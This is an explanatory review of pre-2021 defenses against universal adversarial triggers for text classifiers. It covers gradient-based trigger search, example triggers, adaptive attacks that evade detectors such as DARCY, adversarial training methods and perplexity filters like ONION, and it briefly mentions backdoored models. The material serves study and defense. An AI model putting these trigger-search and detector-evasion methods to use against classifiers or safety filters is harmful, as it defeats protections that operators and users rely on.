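# Defenses against universal text triggers before large language models

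## How universal triggers are found, and what a defense is tested against

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and ordinary email. A universal trigger is a short, fixed sequence of words that pushes a classifier to an answer of the attacker's choosing on almost any text that contains it. Once an attacker has found the sequence, anyone can paste it in front of a text, without access to the classifier or further computation. Between about 2018 and 2021, researchers built several kinds of defense for the classifiers of the time. They retrained the classifier on attacked texts, put filters and detectors around it, and in one case planted weaknesses in it so that an attacker's search would find them.

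Universal attacks come from image recognition. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) traces them to a 2017 finding by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that a single faint pattern can make a classifier mislabel most of the natural images it is added to. The attacker can keep the pattern faint by setting an exact limit on how much any pixel changes. Words can't be changed by similarly small amounts, so attackers on text leave the original words alone and limit the number of words they add.

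Wallace, Feng and colleagues extended universal attacks to text in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), as did Behjati and colleagues at about the same time. The best-known trigger from the Wallace paper is "zoning tapping fiennes", which makes a sentiment classifier label positive film reviews as negative. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) still cites it as an example of the ungrammatical triggers that simple heuristics catch. However, *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already shown how to find natural triggers, which read like ordinary English.

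### The search

Write *f*ₜ(*x*) for the probability that the classifier gives to the target class *t* on input *x*, and *S* + *x* for the text with the trigger *S* in front. The attacker collects inputs whose true class is something other than *t* and looks for the sequence *S* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

L(*S*) = − Σ log *f*ₜ(*S* + *x*)

The sum runs over all the collected inputs. Le, Park and Lee (2021) write the objective this way in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*; Wallace and colleagues write it as an average of the classifier's loss for the target class, which is equivalent. Because of the logarithm, an input that the classifier already assigns to the target class with probability 0.9 contributes about 0.1 to the sum, while one at 0.01 contributes 4.6. Inputs with a low target-class probability therefore dominate the sum, and a trigger cannot score well by fooling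 the classifier very thoroughly on only a few texts.

A vocabulary of 19,000 words gives nearly seven trillion three-word sequences, too many to run each one on the whole batch of inputs. The search instead uses a method from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017). A neural classifier represents every word as an embedding, a list of numbers, and the gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each number changes. One forward and one backward pass are then enough to estimate the effect of every possible swap, whereas testing the swaps directly takes a forward pass for each. *HotFlip* used the estimate to attack one text at a time, mostly by changing characters. Wallace and colleagues averaged the gradient over a batch of texts, which makes the result universal.

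Their search goes as follows:

1. The attacker fixes the trigger's length and fills it with neutral words, for instance "the the the". Longer triggers do more damage and shorter ones are harder to notice.
2. The search puts the trigger in front of a batch of inputs, runs the classifier, and computes the gradient *g* of the loss at each trigger word's embedding, averaged over the batch.
3. For each position it scores every word *w* in the vocabulary by (*e*ᵥ − *e*) · *g*, where *e*ᵥ is the embedding of *w* and *e* that of the word now in place. The score is a straight-line estimate of how much the swap would change the loss. The search keeps the lowest-scoring words, 20 of them in the sentiment experiments.
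4. It puts these candidates into the trigger, runs the classifier on each version, and keeps the version or versions with the lowest actual loss. Then it moves one position to the right. Computer scientists call this a beam search, and the number of versions it carries forward is the beam size.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 on further batches until the loss stops falling.

For example, suppose the current word has the two-dimensional embedding (0, 0) and the gradient there is (0.5, −1). A candidate at (1, 1) scores 1 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = −0.5, and a candidate at (−1, 1) scores −1 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = −1.5. By this estimate, the word at (−1, 1) will lower the loss three times as much, so the search tries it first. The score is only an estimate because a neural network's loss is not linear and a word may lie far from the one it replaces. If running the model shows that the word at (1, 1) lowers the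 loss more, the search uses that word instead.

Wallace and colleagues found that testing more candidates per position greatly improved the attack, while a wider beam helped little or not at all for classifiers, so they kept only one version of the trigger at each step. They also restarted the search from different random words and reached about the same loss each time, so they concluded that many effective triggers exist. This makes a blacklist less reliable, since another run of the search may well find a trigger that isn't on it.

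### The damage

On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film reviews, the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky" cut its accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Wallace and colleagues had barred sentiment words from the search, since putting "amazing" in front of a bad review arguably changes the review's meaning. Longer triggers lowered accuracy further. On positive reviews, it fell to 46% with a one-word trigger and 13% with a ten-word trigger.

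The worst results were on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the classifier must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Adding one word cut accuracy on the entailment pairs from 89.94% to 0.55%. One model labelled 99.43% of those pairs contradictions when "nobody" was added before the second sentence. The search used the gradients of two models, but a third lost more accuracy than either, even though Wallace and colleagues had kept it out of the search and it built its word representations differently. Hiding a classifier's weights therefore gives little protection if the attacker can train a similar model.

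A single word can be such an effective trigger on SNLI largely because of the training data. "Nobody" appears in contradictions so often that, by a standard measure, no other word is more strongly associated with that label, and the models had evidently learned this association. Wallace and colleagues brought one model's entailment accuracy below 4% without a search, by adding "no", "tv" or "naked", which are all strongly associated with contradiction in the data. Learned associations also explain why triggers work less well on contradiction pairs, which lost only 8 to 19 points of accuracy on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models lean toward entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger cannot add shared words to every pair.

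Le and colleagues repeated the attack on a convolutional classifier for Movie Reviews, another set of film reviews. A two-token trigger lowered its accuracy to 1.7% when the negative class was the target and 0.4% when the positive class was. Three attacks that compute a separate change for each text, also limited to changing two tokens, left accuracy between 25.9% and 91.9%. In a test closer to real abuse, they trained a fake-news detector with 75% accuracy on a public set of over 4,000 articles. A three-token trigger at the end of each article lowered its accuracy to 5% on real news and 16% on fake news. Human readers gave little warning of the trigger. In a survey of 78 people, 250-word articles scored 7.4 out of 10 for readability both with and without it.

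### Datasets, classifiers and measures

Le and colleagues tested their own defense and five rival detectors on four public datasets, with texts of about 20 to 40 words:

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Words per text | Texts | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews (MR) | positive or negative | 2 | 21 | 11,000 | 19,000 |
| Sentiment Treebank (SST) | positive or negative | 2 | 19 | 101,000 | 16,000 |
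| Subjectivity (SJ) | opinion or factual statement | 2 | 24 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| AG News (AG) | world, sports, business, or science and technology | 4 | 38 | 120,000 | 71,000 |

Where a dataset had no standard split, they used 80% for training, 10% for the attacker's search and 10% for the final test, so that each trigger was tested on texts the search had not used. They started each search from random words (such as "gem queen shoe") instead of "the the the", and averaged the results of at least three runs.

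The classifiers were of three kinds: a recurrent network (RNN), a convolutional network (CNN) and BERT. The RNN reads a text word by word and updates a running summary. The CNN slides windows of two to four words over the text and keeps the strongest response from each of its pattern detectors. Each of these two had about 6 million parameters. BERT, a transformer that Google pretrained on a large body of text before it was fitted to particular tasks, had 109 million. All three are tiny compared with later language models, and searching their vocabularies takes little compute.

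Accuracy under attack is the natural measure for a defense that tries to keep the classifier's answers correct. A detector, however, only decides whether an input contains a trigger. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacked inputs that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Both depend on how suspicious an input must look before the detector flags it. The detection AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance over all such thresholds. It is the probability that the detector ranks a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than chance.

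The false positive rate deserves more attention than it usually gets. Suppose a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, and one input in a hundred carries a trigger. Out of 10,000 inputs, the detector catches 95 of the 100 attacks but also flags 495 clean texts, so more than four in five alarms are false. Le and colleagues also report the classifier's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) on clean text, because a defense is of little use if it makes the classifier much worse for ordinary users.

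### Attackers who know about the defense

All these measures assume a fixed attack. A defender who runs the original trigger search against a new detector and reports a TPR of 99% has shown only that the detector catches triggers from that search. An attacker who learns of the detector will change the search, which makes the attack adaptive. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defense is complete, using everything known about it and limited only by the agreed threat model (the statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do).

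Work on images had already shown how much this matters. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors and evaded all of them. One, by Gong and colleagues, was a second neural network trained to classify each image as tampered with or not. On handwritten digits, it caught 98% of the attacks by an adversary who did not know it was there. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and detector into one function with an extra class, "adversarial", whose score was highest exactly when the detector flagged the image. They ran an ordinary attack on this function, targeting a wrong digit, so any image that reached its target had fooled both networks. The attack succeeded every time, and the images needed only about 10% more distortion than without a detector.

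Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that the share of defense papers with an adaptive evaluation rose from close to zero in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. They then tested thirteen recent defenses from leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented all of them, although almost all had come with an adaptive evaluation. A common failing was that the defenders had reused an attack designed against an earlier defense without considering how to adapt it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were mostly simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses, so they hold that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

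One successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but a failed attack may only mean that the defender did not try hard enough to break the defense. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call resistance to an attacker who is unaware of the defense a "bare-minimum", and see no justification for studying that attacker at all. They start from Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system must stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. The defender may keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

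### Six levels of attacker

Le and colleagues classified their attackers by knowledge and method. Their defense, DARCY, plants trapdoors by training the classifier to treat certain words as strong signs of the target class. The defender expects the attacker's search to settle on those words or their neighbours, and trains a detector to recognise their effect on the classifier.

| Attacker | Has the classifier's weights | Knows that trapdoors exist | Has the detector | Skips the top-ranked words |
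|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | yes | no | no | no |
| Advanced | yes | no | no | yes |
| Adaptive | yes | yes | no | no |
| Advanced adaptive | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Oracle | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Black-box | no | no | no | no |

The novice attacker runs the original trigger search without suspecting a defense. The advanced attacker also doesn't know about trapdoors, but distrusts words that work too well. At each step, this attacker discards the top *P* candidates (*P* = 20 in the main experiment) and chooses among the rest. This makes the attack somewhat weaker, but the attacker hopes to avoid anything the defender may have planted.

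An adaptive attacker knows that the classifier contains trapdoors but does not know which words they are, and cannot see the detector. The attacker therefore runs the trigger search several times (ten in one set of experiments), treats the resulting triggers as probable trapdoors, and trains a surrogate detector on texts that contain them. The attacker then searches for triggers that the surrogate fails to flag. The advanced adaptive attacker does all this and also skips the top *P* candidates. In the hardest test, it skips as many as 30 of the 40 candidates that the search considers.

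The oracle attacker has access to both the classifier and the real detector, so they can search for triggers that also evade the detector, much as Carlini and Wagner did with images. The black-box attacker has access to neither, so they train a copy of the classifier, run the search on the copy, and hope that the trigger transfers to the original.

By the standard of Carlini and colleagues, results against the novice count for almost nothing. The advanced attacker is only a slightly better test, since being wary of strong words in general is far from attacking a known defense. The serious tests begin with the adaptive attacker. The oracle differs from the adaptive attacker only in having access to the detector, so the detector is DARCY's secret key. Such a key should be easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries. With five trapdoors per class, Le and colleagues could train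 a detector in 2 seconds for Movie Reviews and 69 seconds for AG News. But a new detector for the same trapdoors would probably behave much like the old one, so after a leak the defender would also have to choose new trapdoor words and retrain the classifier. The adaptive attacker's surrogate tests whether an attacker can extract the key through queries.

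## Adversarial training on known triggers and on perturbed embeddings

The most obvious defense against a known trigger is to train on it, which is the simplest form of adversarial training. The defender puts the trigger in front of training texts, keeps their correct labels, and retrains the classifier until it classifies the texts correctly despite the trigger. Unlike a detector, this method raises no false alarms, and the classifier still classifies attacked texts instead of rejecting them. But a classifier can learn to ignore one trigger without becoming any harder to attack with another.

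### Spam filters and distractor sentences

Spammers had something close to a universal trigger long before anyone attacked neural text classifiers. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek studied how spammers pad their messages with words typical of legitimate email. They trained two common kinds of filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. Both kinds give each word a fixed weight and block a message if its weights add up to more than a threshold. A word that counts toward legitimate email therefore does so in every message, so a list of such "good words" helps any spam. After sending about 4,300 test messages to the maximum entropy filter, a spammer could get half of the blocked spam through by adding about 20 good words. With 69,000 test messages, the spammer could find better words and needed only nine.

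Lowd and Meek then tried retraining the filters on altered spam. They took 5,000 new messages and added words to each spam message from a list of 1,000 good words, one at a time and at random, until the message got past the filter. If 100 words weren't enough, they left the message as it was. They added the altered messages to the training data, using the number of copies that gave the best test results, and tested the retrained filters on another 5,000 messages. Before retraining, the attack had reduced the amount of spam blocked by 63% or 87% for naive Bayes, depending on the word list, and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had without any attack.

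Retraining appeared to solve the problem completely, but it was tested only on spam that carried words from the same lists as the spam in the training data. A spammer could have built a new list with a few thousand more test messages, and had plenty of words to choose from, since some of the searches had found 5,000 good words. Lowd and Meek call retraining the only effective remedy they found, and write that they "assume (and hope!)" that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

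Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, did change the attack after retraining. Their systems answered questions about a Wikipedia paragraph by picking out a few words from it. The attack added a sentence to the end of the paragraph that resembled the question but did not answer it. When the question was which quarterback had been 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, for example, the added sentence gave the jersey number of a quarterback named Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the system answered "Jeff Dean". These distractors lowered the average F1 score of sixteen systems from 75.4 to 36.4. (F1 here measures how far the words of the system's answer overlap with those of the correct one.)

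Jia and Liang retrained one system, BiDAF, on the original examples plus a copy of each with a distractor sentence added. They then tested it after making two small changes to the distractors, moving them to the beginning of the paragraph and using different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean".

| Test paragraphs | F1 before retraining | F1 after retraining |
|---|---|---|
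| No distractor | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Original distractor | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Changed distractor | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining recovered 36 points against the distractor used in training but only 5 against the changed one. Jia and Liang suspected that the system had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, confirmed this with a newer system. After retraining on the original distractor, it scored 79.6 against that distractor, 52.0 when the distractor moved to the beginning, and 46.9 when the fake answers changed as well. The change of position caused most of the loss.

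Wang and Bansal propose varying the distractors used in retraining. They put them at random places in the paragraph and drew the fake answers from all the answers in the training set, so that neither position nor wording would identify a distractor. The retrained system scored between 76 and 77.5 wherever the distractor stood and whichever fake answers it used, and its score on clean paragraphs fell only from 84.7 to 83.5. Retraining can therefore generalize across the features that the defender thinks to vary. But every distractor in these tests was still made the same way, by rewriting the question as a statement with a wrong answer.

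Jia and Liang's stronger attack searches for ten arbitrary words to add to each paragraph, and it lowered the average F1 of four systems to 6.7. They couldn't retrain on it because every example needs a separate search, with up to thousands of queries. A universal trigger takes only one search for the whole training set, so it is practical for the defender to search again after each retraining.

### A new search after every retraining

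Arockiaraj and colleagues built a loop of this kind in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, their 2026 paper on triggers that look like natural phrases. They worked with the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and attacked in one direction, with triggers that make negative reviews come out as positive. The loop runs as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the original reviews.
2. Run the trigger search against the current classifier and add what it finds to a set of triggers.
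3. Pick triggers at random from the set and put them in front of a chosen share of the training reviews, without changing the labels.
4. Train the classifier on these reviews, with or without the original ones, for up to five passes through the data.
5. Go back to step 2.

They stopped after 100 rounds, which took around two hours. The final results were:

| Training data in the later rounds | Accuracy without a trigger | Accuracy with a trigger |
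|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 82.5% | 3.0% |
| Original reviews, plus triggers on 60% of them | 78.7% | 32.9% |
| Original reviews, plus triggers on all of them | 78.0% | 32.9% |
| Reviews with triggers only | 83.9% | 48.8% |

The gain is large, but the defense is far from complete. Even in the best setting, a trigger lowers accuracy by 35 points, to slightly below random guessing between two classes. In the abstract, the improvement is from 12% to 48%, but in the results it starts from 3.0%. The 12% matches a different experiment in the paper, in which a trigger chosen partly for its fluency cut accuracy on negative reviews to 12.1%, so the baseline for retraining should be 3.0%.

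How to interpret the 48.8% depends on whether the final triggers were new to the classifier. The paper describes a new search in every round but does not explicitly say that the last figure comes from a search against the final classifier. It probably does, because retraining in the spam and distractor experiments removed nearly all the effect of an attack that was repeated unchanged. Since this classifier still loses 35 points after 100 rounds, it is most likely facing triggers it hasn't seen. If so, the loop is a better test than either of the older ones, because the attacker can respond to each retraining.

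This is still a mild test, because attacked accuracy fluctuated considerably between rounds, and an attacker who ran the search several times and kept the best trigger could expect to do more damage than a single search does. The loop is also slow to take effect. In a shorter trial of 20 rounds, Arockiaraj and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings, and attacked accuracy ended between 11% and 23%. They found no significant difference between amounts of training per round, although with triggers on 60% of the reviews, the trial with one pass per round finished at 11.4% and the trials with five or ten passes at 23.1%. The large fluctuations make it hard to rank the settings by their final figures.

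Another problem with the measure is that Arockiaraj and colleagues computed accuracy only on negative reviews, the class that the trigger was meant to flip. A classifier that had become more likely to answer "negative" would score higher with or without the trigger. This could explain why the best setting shows better accuracy on clean text than no retraining. Arockiaraj and colleagues instead attribute the improvement to the triggers making the training data more diverse, and they conclude that the original weakness lay more in the dataset than in the model. Accuracy on positive reviews would help to decide between the two explanations.

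Defenders can also train a separate detector on the triggers they find, leaving the classifier unchanged. SelfATK, one of the detectors that Le and colleagues compared with DARCY, works this way.

### Triggers that change the meaning

Adversarial training assumes that the defender knows the correct label of an attacked text. The assumption held in the spam experiments, since an advertisement with a hundred innocent words at the end is still an advertisement. Jia and Liang checked it with human readers, whose F1 score fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 when they saw a randomly chosen distractor. In sentiment analysis, the assumption can easily fail, because a trigger that contains sentiment words can change the correct label. Wallace and colleagues barred such words from their search for this reason, but Arockiaraj and colleagues did not. Their triggers against positive reviews include "irredeemably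 disgusting garbage", and their triggers against negative reviews include "wondrously radiant vitality".

A review that opens with "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and then calls the film "visually imaginative" and "thoroughly delightful" is no longer clearly positive. A classifier that labels it negative may be wrong, or may have given a reasonable answer about a text that now contains both views. The reviews in this dataset average about 19 words, so three strong words at the front make up a good part of the review.

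Simple baselines in the same paper suggest that plain sentiment accounts for much of the drop in accuracy. Putting "bad bad bad" in front of positive reviews lowered accuracy from 91.0% to 37.8% without any search. The best trigger from the ordinary search, "sucks lifeless lifeless", lowered it to 8.6%, so repeating an everyday word produced nearly two-thirds of that drop. The words "good", "funny" and "comedy", which are simply frequent in positive reviews, lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 89.3% to 44.2%.

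This makes the retraining results hard to interpret. Some of the 35 points of accuracy still lost to the trigger may not reflect errors, in which case the retrained classifier is better than it looks. On the other hand, the loop repeatedly trains the classifier on bad reviews that begin with lavish praise and carry the label "negative". The classifier could reduce its loss by giving less weight to praise in the first few words, which would look like robustness. It would then be more likely to misclassify sincere positive reviews that open with praise, which the accuracy figures leave out. Running the same loop with sentiment words excluded from the search would remove most of the doubt, and the attack would still be serious, as "zoning tapping fiennes" shows.

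### Training on the worst nearby embeddings

Adding a real word to a training example can change the example's meaning, and finding a harmful word requires a search. Researchers can avoid both problems by perturbing the embeddings of the existing words instead. They can change an embedding by arbitrarily small amounts, as with the pixels of an image, and use the gradient to find the small change that most increases the model's loss.

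Let *X* be the embeddings of all the words in a text, *y* the correct label, *θ* the weights of the classifier, and L the loss, which is high when the classifier gives *y* a low probability. The perturbation *δ* is a table of numbers with the same shape as *X*. Its size ‖*δ*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all its entries, and *ε* is the largest size allowed. Training then looks for the weights that solve

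min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of L(*f*(*X* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ]

The inner part finds the most harmful small change to each text, and the outer part adjusts the weights so that even this change does little harm. If training succeeds perfectly, no perturbation up to size *ε* can raise the loss much on the training texts. Computing the inner maximum exactly is infeasible for neural networks, so the three methods below approximate it in different ways.

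**PGD** (projected gradient descent) is the standard method, which Madry and colleagues introduced for images. For each batch of texts it does the following:

1. Start with a small random *δ*.
2. Run the classifier forward and backward to get the gradient *g* of the loss with respect to *δ*.
3. Move *δ* a fixed distance *α* in the direction of *g*, which raises the loss.
4. If *δ* is now larger than *ε*, scale it back to size *ε*. This is the projection.
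5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 *K* times, then update the weights once, using the loss at *X* + *δ*.

Suppose that *δ* has only two entries and currently equals (0.6, 0.1), that *ε* = 1 and *α* = 1, and that the gradient is (3, 4). The gradient has length 5, so the step is (0.6, 0.8), which takes *δ* to (1.2, 0.9). Its length is now 1.5, which exceeds *ε*, and scaling it back to length 1 gives (0.8, 0.6). *δ* is still within the limit, but it has turned toward the more harmful direction.

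The drawback is that training takes about *K* + 1 times as long as usual, because each weight update takes *K* passes through the network to find the perturbation and one more for the update itself.

**FreeAT** reduces this computation by using each backward pass twice. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) pointed out that the pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also give the gradient for the input with almost no extra computation. Their method runs the classifier on the perturbed batch, then uses one gradient to update the weights and the other to strengthen the perturbation. It repeats this *m* times on the same batch so that the perturbation can build up, and starts the next batch from the resulting perturbation. To keep the total work constant, it goes through the dataset only 1/*m* as many times.

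Shafahi and colleagues tested FreeAT on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. An ordinary classifier had 95.0% accuracy on clean images and 0% under a 20-step PGD attack. Seven-step PGD training gave 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under attack, and took 5,418 minutes. FreeAT with *m* = 8 gave 86.0% and 46.8% in 785 minutes, about as long as ordinary training.

**FreeLB** adapts FreeAT to language models. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *FreeLB* that FreeAT changes the weights at every step, so each new perturbation is computed for weights the classifier no longer has. FreeLB instead keeps the weights fixed while it takes *K* steps of PGD. It also collects the gradient for the weights at each step, which would otherwise be discarded, and then updates the weights once with the average. The effect is like training on a batch *K* times as large, with *K* versions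 of each text at different points on the way to the worst one, whereas PGD trains only on the last version.

Despite its name, FreeLB adds computing time because it makes *K* passes for each update. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on logical reasoning, describes a system that scored 57.53 both with FreeLB and with a penalty for inconsistent predictions, which needs less computation. The team used this penalty when it moved to a larger model.

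Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB to further improve accuracy on clean inputs, not to stop attackers. Adversarial training usually lowers this accuracy in image recognition, but others had already seen it improve accuracy on language tasks. FreeLB raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. When Zhu and colleagues shifted a text's embeddings, the loss rose less after FreeLB than after PGD training, but they did not build actual attacks with words.

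### Results against triggers

In *Bypassing DARCY Defense*, Peng, He and colleagues (2024) tested all three methods against IndisUAT, a trigger search they designed to get past DARCY's detector. The table gives each classifier's accuracy (%) under attack on the Subjectivity (SJ) and AG News (AG) datasets.

| Dataset | Classifier | No defense | PGD | FreeAT | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SJ | RNN | 7.7 | 61.5 | 55.5 | 66.3 |
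| SJ | CNN | 12.1 | 35.7 | 48.0 | 29.5 |
| SJ | BERT | 48.8 | 43.8 | 42.7 | 44.1 |
| AG | RNN | 52.6 | 78.3 | 79.1 | 79.8 |
| AG | CNN | 26.2 | 59.6 | 54.2 | 42.5 |
| AG | BERT | 32.9 | 44.6 | 58.5 | 19.4 |

The recurrent network gained the most. On AG News, its accuracy on clean text was about 87% after each kind of training, and the trigger lowered that by only 7 to 9 points. This is a fairly good defense by the standards of the field, although Peng and colleagues write that adversarial training usually fails against universal triggers. On Subjectivity, FreeLB raised the recurrent network's accuracy under attack from 7.7% to 66.3%, which is still only 16 points better than guessing between two classes. The convolutional network also gained in every case, though less evenly.

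BERT did not follow the pattern. On Subjectivity, all three methods lowered its accuracy under attack by 5 or 6 points. On AG News, PGD and FreeAT helped, but FreeLB lowered accuracy under attack from 32.9% to 19.4%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four classes. FreeLB also lowered BERT's clean accuracy on AG News, but only from 88.7% to 87.5%, which is too small a drop to explain the result. Clean accuracy did not fall in any of the other seventeen combinations.

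### Why small shifts might not cover added words

A natural explanation for the failures is that this training prepares the classifier for the wrong attack. A trigger adds words to the text without changing the existing ones. The perturbation *δ* has the same shape as *X*, so it can shift the existing words but cannot add new ones.

Zhu and colleagues make a claim that seems to contradict this. They call their adversary "strictly stronger" than one restricted to real text, because it can move an embedding to places where no word lies. That is true of an adversary with no limit on size, but training uses a small *ε*, precisely so that the text keeps its meaning. To compare the sizes, imagine that every text begins with three empty slots filled with zeros. Adding a trigger then means writing the embeddings *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃ into the slots, and the size of this perturbation is

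√(‖*e*₁‖² + ‖*e*₂‖² + ‖*e*₃‖²)

To cover the trigger, *ε* would have to be at least this large. But a limit that allows three whole words to be added would also let the adversary change "good" to "bad" in the text itself, making the label wrong. A single size limit therefore cannot allow added words and also protect the meaning of the existing ones. An adversary that perturbs only the empty slots could do both, but PGD, FreeAT and FreeLB as described here do not distinguish those slots from the existing words.

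Adversarial training on perturbed embeddings therefore offers no guarantee against triggers, but the recurrent network on AG News still kept about nine-tenths of its accuracy. Some of the protection against small shifts must carry over to added words, at least for some models, possibly because the training flattens the loss in general. If the output changes less when any embedding moves, a single strange word may also be less able to override the rest of the text. This flattening is not guaranteed to extend to distances as large as a whole word, which might be why the benefit varies so much.

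A less encouraging explanation is that the trigger search may now miss effective triggers that still exist, because it uses gradients to choose candidate words and adversarial training changes those gradients. Work on images gives this concern some support. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that PGD training with few steps leaves a very uneven loss surface, which stronger attacks can exploit. To distinguish between the two explanations, one could search for triggers on an ordinary classifier and then try them on the hardened one. If they still worked, the training would have made the weakness harder to find without removing it.

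Peng and colleagues report no experiment on why the defenses succeed or fail, and there are reasons to be cautious about their comparison. They do not give the perturbation size *ε* or the number of steps *K*, though a larger value of either could make a great difference. The three methods solve nearly the same problem, yet on AG News they left BERT with accuracies from 19.4% to 58.5%. This wide range suggests that the outcome depends heavily on details of the training or on which trigger the search found.

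The undefended figures are also uncertain. For the recurrent network, the 7.7% and 52.6% in the "no defense" column match the numbers Peng and colleagues give elsewhere in the paper for classifiers protected by DARCY. If those classifiers contained trapdoors, they may have been easier to attack than ordinary ones, which would exaggerate the gain from adversarial training. For BERT on AG News, the paper gives 32.9% in one of these places and 62.7% in the other. If 62.7% is the right baseline, all three kinds of training made BERT worse.

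IndisUAT targets detectors rather than adversarial training, so it uses only triggers that keep the detector's output close to its output on clean text. Against a classifier without a detector, an attacker could drop this restriction, choose from more triggers, and probably do more damage. Even the good results for the recurrent network are therefore best read as an upper limit on its accuracy under attack.

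## Filters for rare, ungrammatical or improbable words

A defender can, without retraining the classifier, inspect each text before classifying it and reject the text or delete suspicious words. Early triggers seemed easy to catch this way. Song and colleagues point out in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* that the words in the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" occur 14 times on average in the training text of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), compared with 6,700 times for words in ordinary inputs.

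### Word frequency

These averages make filtering look easier than it is. A few very common words, such as "the" and "of", raise the average for ordinary text, but film reviews also contain many names and unusual adjectives. A filter that rejected every text with a rare word would therefore reject many genuine reviews. Averaging over the whole text would make the trigger hard to detect, because adding three words with a count of 14 to a 19-word review with an average of 6,700 lowers the average only to about 5,800. A better rule would flag several rare words in a row, though it would also flag lists of actors.

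Attackers can also use common words, which a filter for rare words would miss. *T-Miner*, a tool that checks classifiers for planted weaknesses, raised three false alarms on models trained on Yelp reviews. *T-Miner* (2021) traces all three to universal perturbations made mostly of very positive words, such as "delicious" and "amazing", which occur in 20% and 15% of the positive training reviews. Words without strong sentiment can work too. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, Song and colleagues lowered accuracy on neutral pairs from 86.5% to 2.5% by putting the common words "there is no" before the second sentence.

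### Language-model loss and grammar checkers

A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, so it can also catch common words in an unlikely order. For a text of *n* words, the average loss is

loss = − (1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁)

and the perplexity is *e* raised to this loss. A perplexity of 100 means that the words were as hard to predict, on average, as a random pick from 100 equally likely words. Most of the filters below use GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019.

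A limit on the perplexity of the whole text has the same problem as a limit on frequency, because clean texts vary so much. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) studies backdoors, which attackers create by adding a trigger to some of the training texts so that the finished model responds to it. The paper reports that someone going through the SST training data in order of perplexity would have to read about 20,000 texts to find 80% of the altered ones.

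Grammar checkers are weaker still. Song and colleagues tested two online checkers, Scribens and Chegg Writing, which reported error rates of 15.63% and 28.13% per word on SST triggers from the original search. The paper lists six of these triggers with 32 words in all, so the rates fit totals of five and nine errors, which is very few for phrases like "drown soggy mixes soggy timeout". These checkers look for mistakes that people make, such as a verb that does not agree with its subject, and a string of unrelated words may contain none. Song and colleagues give no error rate for clean text, but SST reviews are in lower case with spaces before the punctuation, which would probably cause many false alarms.

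### ONION: deleting one word at a time

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, look for the individual words that make a text improbable. They designed the filter against backdoors, whose triggers are often meaningless strings such as "cf". ONION works as follows:

1. Compute the perplexity *p*₀ of the whole text with GPT-2.
2. Delete each word *w*ᵢ in turn and compute the perplexity *p*ᵢ of what remains.
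3. Give each word the suspicion score *f*ᵢ = *p*₀ − *p*ᵢ, which is high if the text reads better without it.
4. Delete every word whose score exceeds a threshold, and classify the rest.

The defender sets the threshold as low as possible without hurting accuracy on clean texts, or at zero if there are no clean texts to test on.

Here is an invented example. The text is "a warm cf and funny film", and its perplexity is 400.

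| Word deleted | Perplexity of the rest | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| a | 430 | −30 |
| warm | 385 | 15 |
| cf | 120 | 280 |
| and | 450 | −50 |
| funny | 390 | 10 |
| film | 470 | −70 |

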